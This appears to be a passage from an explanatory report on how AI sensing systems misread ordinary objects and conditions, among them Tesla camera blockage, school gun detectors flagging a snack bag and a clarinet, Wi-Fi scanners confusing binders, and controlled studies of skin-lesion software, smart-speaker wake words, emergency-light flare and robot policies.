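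Detecting the problem is only useful if the driver notices the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any studies of the effect on safety. A driver who is looking away from the screen will not see a silent yellow message. But a quieter alert may be reasonable if the old one sounded too often, because drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

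Public statements by Tesla and Musk may also have given drivers reason to think they needed no warning about poor conditions. NHTSA lists 15 such statements for Tesla to explain, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

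NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether misses increased as a result. A higher threshold would have both effects. There is no public evidence that Tesla made this trade-off, but the counts NHTSA has requested could show whether it did.

The request that attracted most attention is for material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. The document is not public, so this is a guess. Musk had told Electrek's editor that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio and that cameras alone would be safer,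 although he conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight answers, including those on photon counting, false braking and the radar document. Those three answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier Tesla response had no public version because the company had requested confidentiality for all of it. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027. The agency can then close the case or seek a recall.

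### Snow on a parked car's cameras

This failure to detect a blocked camera has also occurred at parking speed. Actually Smart Summon lets a Tesla owner use a phone app to move the car a short distance with nobody in the driver's seat. In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, Summon did not detect the blockage, and the car drove through a snowy car park into an unoccupied parked vehicle. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) notes that the app showed the obstructed camera view in both cases, but neither user stopped the car.

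Human supervision therefore failed even though the evidence was on the screen. NHTSA does not explain why the users did not act. They may have been watching the car instead of the phone, or may have assumed that a car with covered cameras would not move. NHTSA found that app users lacked a complete view around the car, which made impacts harder to foresee.

Snow was a small part of the investigation. NHTSA counted 159 incidents and 97 crashes, mostly minor impacts with parking gates, parked cars and short bollards, and no injuries. There were millions of Summon sessions, so the rate was low. Even with only two million, it would be about one incident per 12,600 sessions. But the count came from complaints to NHTSA and Tesla, and owners do not complain about every minor impact. According to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026), Tesla had reported no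 Summon crashes under the federal crash-reporting order when the investigation opened.

On 15 January 2025, nine days after the investigation began, Tesla released two updates to detect blocked cameras. Two more followed that month to reduce the number of blockages missed because of snow or condensation, which suggests the first two were not enough. NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, citing the low number and severity of the incidents, but did not rule out a safety-related defect.

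### False readings in the air

Two Amazon delivery drones crashed because their software registered a landing while they were still in the air. On 16 December 2024, at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, attributes the shutdowns to faulty lidar readings in light rain, after a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

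The role of rain is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause in the NTSB record, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of weather. The record classes the weather as good enough to fly by sight, which does not rule out light rain. The software update is therefore the better-supported cause, so the drones are a doubtful example of rain misleading a sensor.

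Rain could produce such a reading. From 217 feet, a laser pulse takes about 440 nanoseconds to reach the ground and return. A raindrop half a metre below the sensor would return it in about 3 nanoseconds, much as the ground does after a landing. Amazon said in a blog post, reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that dust could also cause inaccurate altitude readings in rare cases. The company paused deliveries to update the software and said it had met no safety issues from this in flight.

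A second kind of sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing, and its software confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. At 200 feet nothing presses the prongs, so a false lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. It called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. It also said the altitude system now uses several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. In dust, two lidars would give weaker protection than a lidar and a switch, because the dust could cause false readings in both lidars at once.

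Errors of this kind predate machine learning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Its satellites watched for the glow of missile engines, and sunlight reflected from high clouds had produced a similar signal. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he doubted a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. To avoid confusion from reflected sunlight, the designers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The precaution failed that night because of how the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up.

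## Which everyday objects have security and enforcement cameras misread?

In October 2025, three people rejected a false report of a gun at a Maryland school within two minutes. Armed police still came because the report had also gone to the school's principal. The three people could not stop the response the way Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov stopped a false missile warning in 1983, because that warning had to pass through him.

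### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a system that searches the pictures from ordinary security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was sitting outside with three friends after football practice. They were eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

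| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

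*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes what happened next, based on the students' account in a lawsuit they filed a year later. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

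The district's safety staff decide whether to call the police about an alert. Other administrators, including the principal, receive alerts and cancellations only for awareness. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

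If the misreading had been the only failure, the incident would have ended at 7:06. Officers with drawn guns reached the students because the district also failed to communicate its own decision properly.

Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert before the district did and forwarded it, a step the district's timeline leaves out. The district's reviewers recognized the false alarm, but the principal, looking at the same footage on a phone, took it seriously enough to report.

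### The dispute over the trigger

Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed odd lighting, the colours of the bag and Allen's grip on it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* (2025). The inspector general concluded that the alert was based on "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", rather than the bag. Allen was holding an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Matthews reports that the inspector general also named the object's reflective properties, which is closer to Mitchell's explanation.

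Allen's description fits both. He told a local television station that he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out", as quoted in Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution for School* (2025). When police showed him the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

Everyone accepts that the grip mattered, but it is unclear whether the bag also contributed. If the bag's shine and colour set off the alert, Omnilert could train the detector on more pictures of snack bags. That would do little good if the grip set it off, because a phone or a wallet held the same way could also trigger an alert.

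The detector's output can't show whether the hand or the bag triggered the alert, because a detector normally gives one score to a whole region of the picture, and this region contained both. To find out, someone would have to restage the scene with the same camera and light, and have a person hold a Doritos bag, then a phone, then nothing, in the same position. The inspector general's explanation would be right if the empty hand also produced an alert, and Omnilert's would be right if only the bag did.

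### What else the inspector general found

The inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found that it "did not show any bias" in this case. The Banner's explanation is that the software ignores race and gender and looks only at a moving object. This rules out the most direct form of bias, but a system that never records race can still make more errors for one group than another. For instance, a dark object in a dark-skinned hand might show less contrast at dusk, giving the detector less information. To check for such a difference, the district would have to compare false alarms across groups of students who spend similar amounts of time on camera.

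Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white. Examining the software can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's decision after the alert.

District staff told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they produced no attendance records. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners that November.

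### The lawsuit and the 90% score

The four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county's school and police authorities, and the principal. The students allege that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to the complaint quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for* (2026). They want damages and an order barring the district and the police from using Omnilert until they have adequate verification and training. The district is keeping the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

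Matthews reports that, according to the lawsuit, the software assigned a 90% probability that a firearm was present. This figure is one side's allegation, reported in an article that Newsweek produced with the help of an AI assistant, and Omnilert's own records would be much better evidence. It is believable, though, because a system that sends only high-scoring findings gives a high score to every false alarm it sends.

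Even if the number is accurate, it is a confidence score and should not be read as a "90% probability." The inspector general's figures show how much the two can differ. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. If both rates hold for the same period, about 4,000 of every 100,000 flags reached the district, and fewer than 40 required such a call.

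The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figures do not quite support this. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a police officer's holstered pistol would also be correct but need no phone call. The software was probably wrong in a high share of alerts, but the number of police calls does not measure that share.

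The same company is being sued over a gun its system missed. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's system was in use but did not report the handgun. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) cites a CNN report that the shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect it. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how distance, lighting, camera placement and the weapon's visibility limit detection. No court has ruled on those claims. A lower detection threshold might have helped in Nashville if the gun was faintly visible, but it would have sent reviewers in Baltimore County more false alarms over objects like snack bags.

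### A clarinet held like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, an alert from a different system put Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into lockdown. ZeroEyes, the company that runs the system, uses software to find possible guns in camera footage, and its staff check the images before alerting anyone. This time the staff passed on the alert, which described a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon" held "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

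An officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the footage, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a boy with a clarinet. He was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* adds, citing the police report, that he was wearing a tactical vest.

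The costume may have influenced the reviewers more than it influenced the software, which looks for objects that resemble weapons. People use clothing and surroundings to interpret an unclear shape. These clues usually help, but here they suggested a weapon. A clarinet on the shoulder of a child in a school sweatshirt would probably have worried nobody.

ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an ..." and added that sending police was better than not sending them. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. Calling the police could be a reasonable response to an image that strongly resembled a gunman, but the object was a clarinet, so the system misread it. Omnilert likewise maintains that its system operated as designed at Kenwood, but neither company's statement rules out a functional insufficiency.

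The principal's letter asked families to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". The boy told police he did not know that the way he was holding the clarinet would set off an alert. The clarinet counts as a benign artefact even if he had been playing soldier, because he was not trying to fool the software.

Chad Marlow, of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a reviewer who gets a gun alert from a computer and knows that seconds matter will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Alaimo says customers ask for an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". The critic and the company agree that reviewers lean towards "gun" but disagree about whether they should, which depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, says false alarms tire staff until they stop reacting, and send armed officers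 into a school expecting to meet a shooter.

ZeroEyes says its product has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but nobody can weigh those detections against the disruption to schools without knowing how many false alerts its reviewers sent out in the same period. Before the clarinet alert, a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown in 2023 after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person with a rifle.

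### The ring binders at Hempfield

Cameras can detect only visible weapons. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried Wi-AI, a sensor system meant to find hidden ones. Its maker, CurvePoint, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Small devices near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry reflect and distort Wi-Fi signals, and software searches the measurements for patterns it associates with a gun.

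In *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector created with*, Reese (2025) reports that CurvePoint installed AI weapon detectors at five doorways in December 2025. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the system identified concealed weapons in lab tests with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. He gave the same figures in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* and called them "great numbers".

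A 4% false alarm rate is worse than it sounds when many students arrive at once. The superintendent of another district in the trial said 1,000 students came through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. If the 4% applies to each person who walks in, there would be 40 false alarms every morning, or nearly two a minute.

The system did not perform even that well at the school. By November 2026 the school had switched it off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026). The software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, had hoped for 95% accuracy and said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much."

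These objects all contain metal, which reflects radio waves strongly. Wi-Fi wavelengths are also long, about 12 centimetres at one common frequency and 6 at another, so the signals carry little information about finer detail. The steel mechanism of a ring binder and the barrel and slide of a pistol are both long pieces of metal of roughly similar size. A camera can easily tell them apart once they are out of the bag, but a Wi-Fi sensor can detect only much cruder differences.

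Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency", which is a plausible second cause. In a busy doorway, signals bounce off a constantly changing crowd, which a lab test with a few people would not reproduce. That would be a distribution shift, and more training data from the school might reduce it, but a binder would still resemble a pistol.

Hempfield was a trial. Smith described the school as a testing and evaluation site "rather than an operational deployment", and CurvePoint is not currently supporting operational use anywhere. The trial was useful because the school learned about the binders before it relied on the sensor. The district is getting its money back and still has its walk-through detectors.

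Other schools have had the same problem with equipment already in use. The Ambridge Area district, also in Pennsylvania, told parents not to send children to school with any metal objects. CBS News quotes a complaint that ring binders were no longer allowed because the weapon scanner could not tell them from a weapon. Evolv, which makes weapon scanners, said that its system had correctly alerted on an Ambridge student's backpack but that the district had failed to find the gun inside. Searchers who keep finding only binders may well check the next bag less carefully.

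### Errors in traffic enforcement and sport

Four other cases involve cameras used for different purposes. The information comes from news coverage and the people affected, and none of the cases had an official investigation comparable to Kenwood's.

In November 2018, a camera in Ningbo, China, mistook an advertisement on the side of a bus driving through a crossing for a jaywalker. The advertisement showed the face of Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large air-conditioner maker, and a public roadside screen displayed her as an offender. The city's traffic police deleted the record and promised to upgrade the system.

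The software correctly identified the face as Dong's but did not establish whether it belonged to a living person on foot. A car that stops for a stop sign on a billboard makes the same mistake. More pictures of Dong would not have prevented the error, but a check for a body beneath the face might have.

In 2021 a couple in Surrey, England, received a penalty notice for driving in a bus lane in Bath, more than 100 miles away. The picture showed a woman on foot, wearing a T-shirt with the word "KNITTER" on it. Her bag strap crossed the word, and the software had read "KNITTER" as the couple's number plate, KN19 TER. The council cancelled the notice.

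Current British plates have two letters, two digits and three more letters. Plate-reading software can use this pattern to resolve a doubtful character, for example by reading an upright stroke in the third position as a 1 because that position is always a digit. This helps with muddy plates, but it could also turn an ordinary word on a T-shirt into a valid registration. There is no public account of whether the Bath system worked this way.

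Tim Hansen received a €380 fine in the Netherlands in 2023 for holding a phone while driving, but he says he was scratching his head. Dutch police use software to pick out suspect pictures from roadside cameras, and an officer checks each one before a fine goes out, so an officer had apparently agreed with the software. Hansen, who works with such algorithms himself, suggested that the training pictures had included too few drivers with an empty hand beside the head. If so, the software had learned a shortcut, treating a raised hand as evidence of a phone because the two usually appeared together in training. Hansen knew nothing about the training data, so this is an informed guess.

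The fourth error, which cost nobody any money, happened in October 2020, when the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle was streaming its home matches with a camera that automatically followed the ball. During a match against Ayr United, the camera kept turning to a linesman's bald head. From across a pitch, a bald head and a football look pale, round and about the same size. Motion is less help in telling them apart than it is with the moon, because a linesman runs up and down the touchline to keep level with play.

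### What human review did in each case

| Case | Human check before the system's output took effect | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Company staff passed the alert on, district staff cancelled it, and the principal reported it anyway | District staff, 17 minutes before police arrived |
| Lawton Chiles | Company staff passed the alert on | People who looked again at the school's footage |
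| Hempfield | Designated staff were to investigate each alert | The school, during the trial |
| Ningbo | None apparent | The public and the traffic police, after the display |
| Bath | None that caught the error | The couple who received the notice |
| Netherlands | An officer approved the fine | The driver |
| Inverness | None, since the stream was live | Viewers |

Anyone who glanced at the picture in the Bath case would have seen that it showed a woman on foot, not a vehicle. Either nobody looked at it before the notice went out, or somebody looked only at the characters. A council can prevent such errors cheaply by having a person check that each picture contains a vehicle.

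The Dutch and Florida cases are harder because the reviewers apparently did look. A still picture of a hand beside a head may not show whether the hand is holding a phone, and an officer who receives the picture already labelled as a phone offence has a reason to expect one. A few seconds of video would show whether the hand moved as if scratching, and at Lawton Chiles a second look at the footage suggested an instrument. The delay caused by further checking matters much less for a fine, which can wait a day, than for a report of a gunman.

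At Kenwood, the district's reviewers had correctly assessed the alert 11 minutes before the principal contacted the resource officer, so better reviewers would not have changed the outcome. The district needed a way to withdraw the alert from everyone who had received it, for example by replacing the picture on the principal's phone with the word "cancelled".

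## What do controlled tests show about accidental triggers?

A controlled test presents the same scene with and without the suspected trigger, so it could show whether the hand or the snack bag set off the Kenwood alert. Repeating the test on many scenes also gives an error rate for each condition, which a single filmed incident can't provide.

Researchers have run such tests on skin-cancer software, smart speakers, car cameras and robot arms. The skin-cancer and smart-speaker studies appeared between 2019 and 2021, so they are evidence of how these errors arise but not of how current products perform.

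### Ink marks and scale bars on moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Software can estimate from a magnified photograph how likely a mole is to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects this estimate. The software was a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 pictures. The researchers photographed 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

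| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas missed | Harmless moles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 1 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the software flags, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it clears. The ink more than tripled the false alarms on the same moles. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the output highlighted the blue markings. The researchers suggest that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas, so the software may have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma.

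The cropped pictures produced even fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink. Something else near the edge of the pictures may also have misled the software, or the software may work better when the mole fills the frame. The test can't separate these explanations because cropping both removes the edges and makes the mole fill more of the frame.

The ink mainly raised the scores of all the moles together. The chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless mole fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. A higher threshold would therefore have removed many of the false alarms on marked moles, but a clinic that also used it for unmarked moles would have missed more melanomas.

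Dermatologists' pictures often include a scale bar, a small ruler that shows the size of the mole. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a product trained on more than 150,000 pictures, again with 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers, which changed only the pixels the bars covered. This is a tighter control than drawing on skin and taking a second photograph, which can differ slightly in angle or light.

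Without a bar, the software had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%, wrongly flagging 13 of the 107 harmless moles. Four of the six bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, so the software flagged at least 60 harmless moles with each of those bars, and all 107 with one of them. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7%, so the software missed at least one melanoma even with the bar that led it to flag every harmless mole. One bar also reduced the ranking measure to 0.520, barely better than chance, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

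A person would have struggled to guess which four bars would do this, since all six look harmless. The effect on misses is much less certain than the effect on false alarms. There were only 23 melanomas, so each one missed lowers sensitivity by more than four percentage points. The studies also tested the software alone, and a dermatologist might have overruled it when it flagged a plainly harmless mole.

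Both studies recommend keeping the marks out of pictures meant for the software. A doctor can easily do this by taking the photograph before drawing on the skin.

### Words that wake a smart speaker

A smart speaker listens constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa" and is meant to send sound to the maker's servers only after detecting it. When it mistakes another sound for the wake word, it may upload part of a private conversation. Two research groups measured these mistakes in 2020 by playing recordings to smart speakers. Any response to a recording without the wake word is a false alarm, and the researchers can replay the same few seconds to see whether it happens again.

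Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, placed 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. A light sensor on each device's indicator lamp detected when the device woke. The team played 13 samples of about 24 hours each, taken from television series, news broadcasts and collections of recorded speech. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers discarded any that contained the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

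| Wake word | False alarms in 13 days of audio | One of the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 80 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | a ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | "Eddard", a name |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | "a city" |

This amounts to one false alarm about every hour and a half for "Cortana", every three hours for "Alexa" and every 35 hours for "Hey Siri". Nearly all the triggers were speech. Six hours of environmental noise woke none of the speakers, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke "Alexa". Language also mattered, as a speaker set to German mistook "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, for "Amazon".

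Schönherr and colleagues also gained access to the internal software of an older Amazon Echo. The software gave each sound a score between 0 and 1, and the Echo woke when the score was above 0.57, or above 0.43 while playing music or during a call. The lower threshold presumably helps the speaker detect its owner's voice over the music but causes more false alarms. The detector is small because it has to run on the device, so a larger one on Amazon's servers checks its detections.

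Other major makers run a similar check. Overall, the checks let through about half of the false alarms. "Cortana" had the most false alarms on the device, but Microsoft's check let through only 8 of 197, leaving it among the wake words with the fewest. The Echo had to send the sound to the server to be checked, so one or two seconds of speech had already left the house by then.

To find out how much similar sound explains, the researchers had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers. They then measured how far each word is from a wake word:

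L = (1.46·S + 1.30·D + 0.24·I) / N

S is the number of sounds replaced, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of sounds in the wake word. "Commuter" is "computer" without the p, so one of eight sounds is missing and the distance is 1.30 / 8, or about 0.16. An added sound has a weight of only 0.03, which suggests that the detectors tolerated extra sounds much better than missing ones. The full version also weights each sound by how much changing it affected the score of a speech-recognition system.

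A version of this measure worked fairly well for "Computer", as 32 of the 100 nearest words woke the speaker. But similar sound only partly explained the triggers. The 50,000 words produced 826 triggers, and only 255 of these ranked among the 500 nearest words under at least one choice of weights.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix series to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. In the American tests, a speaker listening for "Cortana" had 54 different false alarms, one listening for "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod, which listens for "Hey Siri", had 51. Even the "Cortana" count works out to about one every two and a half hours. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 false alarms an hour comes from the worst pairing of speaker and programme, "Echo" during the teenage drama *Riverdale*.

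The triggers included "head coach" for "Echo", "come here" for "Computer" and "courtesy" for "Cortana". But the researchers often couldn't reproduce a false alarm by reading the subtitles aloud. The trigger was evidently how the words sounded in that scene, including the speaker's voice and accent and the background music. Unclear speech seemed to make false alarms more likely. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most false alarms per word.

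The two studies found very different false alarm rates for "Hey Siri", with 51 in 134 hours against 9 in 312. Their results also differ on how repeatable the errors are. Dubois and colleagues found that most false alarms occurred in fewer than a quarter of the playings, whereas Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of those on the Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten. Different software and programmes may explain some of this, but the counting rules probably matter more. Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that they could confirm by replaying the audio. That rule would exclude many false alarms from a speaker that often wakes only once for the same sound, as the HomePod may have done.

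The higher count is more relevant to an owner, because a false alarm uploads speech whether or not it would happen again, though repeatable false alarms are more useful to an engineer looking for a cause. All these counts may have quickly become outdated. Between November 2019 and February 2020, the Amazon speakers stopped responding to some clips that had previously activated them, which Dubois and colleagues took as a sign that the speakers were adapting to the audio they picked up.

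### Flashing lights on a parked car

In 16 documented crashes, Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Distracted drivers were a primary cause, but their distraction doesn't explain why the cars failed to brake. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), whose finding is also known as EpileptiCar, tested whether the emergency lights themselves could hide a vehicle from a detector.

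The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic carrying a red and blue emergency light. The light was off for 15 seconds, then flashed for 15. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame. While the light was off, the detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9. When the light flashed, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the score from one detector, SSD, fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

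The cause is lens flare. Light from an emergency lamp scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze over the picture, as low sun does, but this haze is coloured and flashes on and off. In a recording of a blue light, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured. This is strong evidence that the lamp caused the swings, because camera shake or a passing cloud would not match its frequency.

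The effect was worst in the dark, where there is little other light to outweigh the flare. With a phone camera five metres from a grey Ford, the lowest confidence score from the detector Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would still have reported the Ford, so a large drop in confidence doesn't always mean a miss. A blue light made little difference to Faster R-CNN, but a red and blue one pushed its score below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames.

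The researchers repeated the test with six more driver-assistance cameras, one from an unnamed carmaker and five sold as accessories. The swings also appeared across these cameras, so they were not specific to Tesla's lens.

The risk to a moving car depends on how long the parked vehicle stays undetected. Suppose a light flashes 1.3 times a second and hides the vehicle for a fifth of each cycle. A car approaching at 65 mph would lose it for about 0.15 seconds at a time, while travelling 4 to 5 metres. Software that keeps an obstacle in memory for half a second could bridge such gaps, but software that requires several detections in a row before braking might keep restarting its count. Many systems use a tracker to link detections from one frame to the next, but the three trackers the team tried did not make up for the lost detections.

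This evidence does not establish what happened in the 16 crashes, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, the crash footage or the software that decides when to brake. They also couldn't explain why radar, in the cars that had it, did not detect the parked vehicle. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights, which makes it more likely that the lights contributed to the crashes. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its reward programme for reported flaws. Flashing lights on a police car are ordinary equipment rather than an adversarial modification, though an attacker could use the same lights on purpose.

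The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, runs each frame through two detectors. The original detector receives the unchanged frame. The second, retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, receives a copy after a neural network has removed the flare. The system combines both sets of detections, so it keeps everything the original detector found.

The researchers tested the processing of the second copy on videos of real emergency vehicles. The YOLOv3 detector improved most. Its average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71, and the share of detections scoring above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. Faster R-CNN's average rose from 0.63 to 0.81, but retraining alone had brought it to 0.80. SSD's average rose by only 0.07. Removing the flare took about 5 milliseconds a frame, and flare removal and YOLOv3 together ran at no less than 38 frames a second.

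The benefit depends on the confidence threshold. After flare removal and retraining, only 7% of YOLOv3's detections scored above 0.8, compared with 24% for the original detector. A carmaker with a threshold that high would keep the original detector's detections but gain few new ones. The tests also covered only vehicles that were really there, so they don't show whether the system produced more false alarms. It could have, because it adds new detections to those of the original detector.

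### Robot arms in a changed scene

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup, and changed one feature of the scene at a time. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had versions with and without an extra camera on the robot's wrist. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

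| What changed | Average of the ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Position and view of the outside camera | 28.5 | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| Starting position of the arm | 30.5 | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| Sensor noise and blur | 50.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 |
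| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Background | 67.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

Moving the camera or the arm's starting position hurt performance most, probably because the policies had learned to link a place in the picture with a movement of the arm. When the camera shifts, the can appears elsewhere in the picture although it hasn't moved, so the arm reaches for the wrong spot. New lighting or a new tabletop changes how the scene looks but leaves everything in the same place.

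The wrist camera helped greatly when the outside camera moved or the light changed, because its close-up view stayed much the same. Three policies still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks when the outside view was blacked out and they had only the wrist camera. The wrist camera didn't help when the arm started from an unfamiliar position, perhaps because the camera then started in the wrong place too.

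For five of the policies, adding unrelated objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. This suggests that the policies had memorised where the target usually was. Their apparent tolerance of new wording was misleading. When the researchers changed the instruction from picking up the soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the policies still tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

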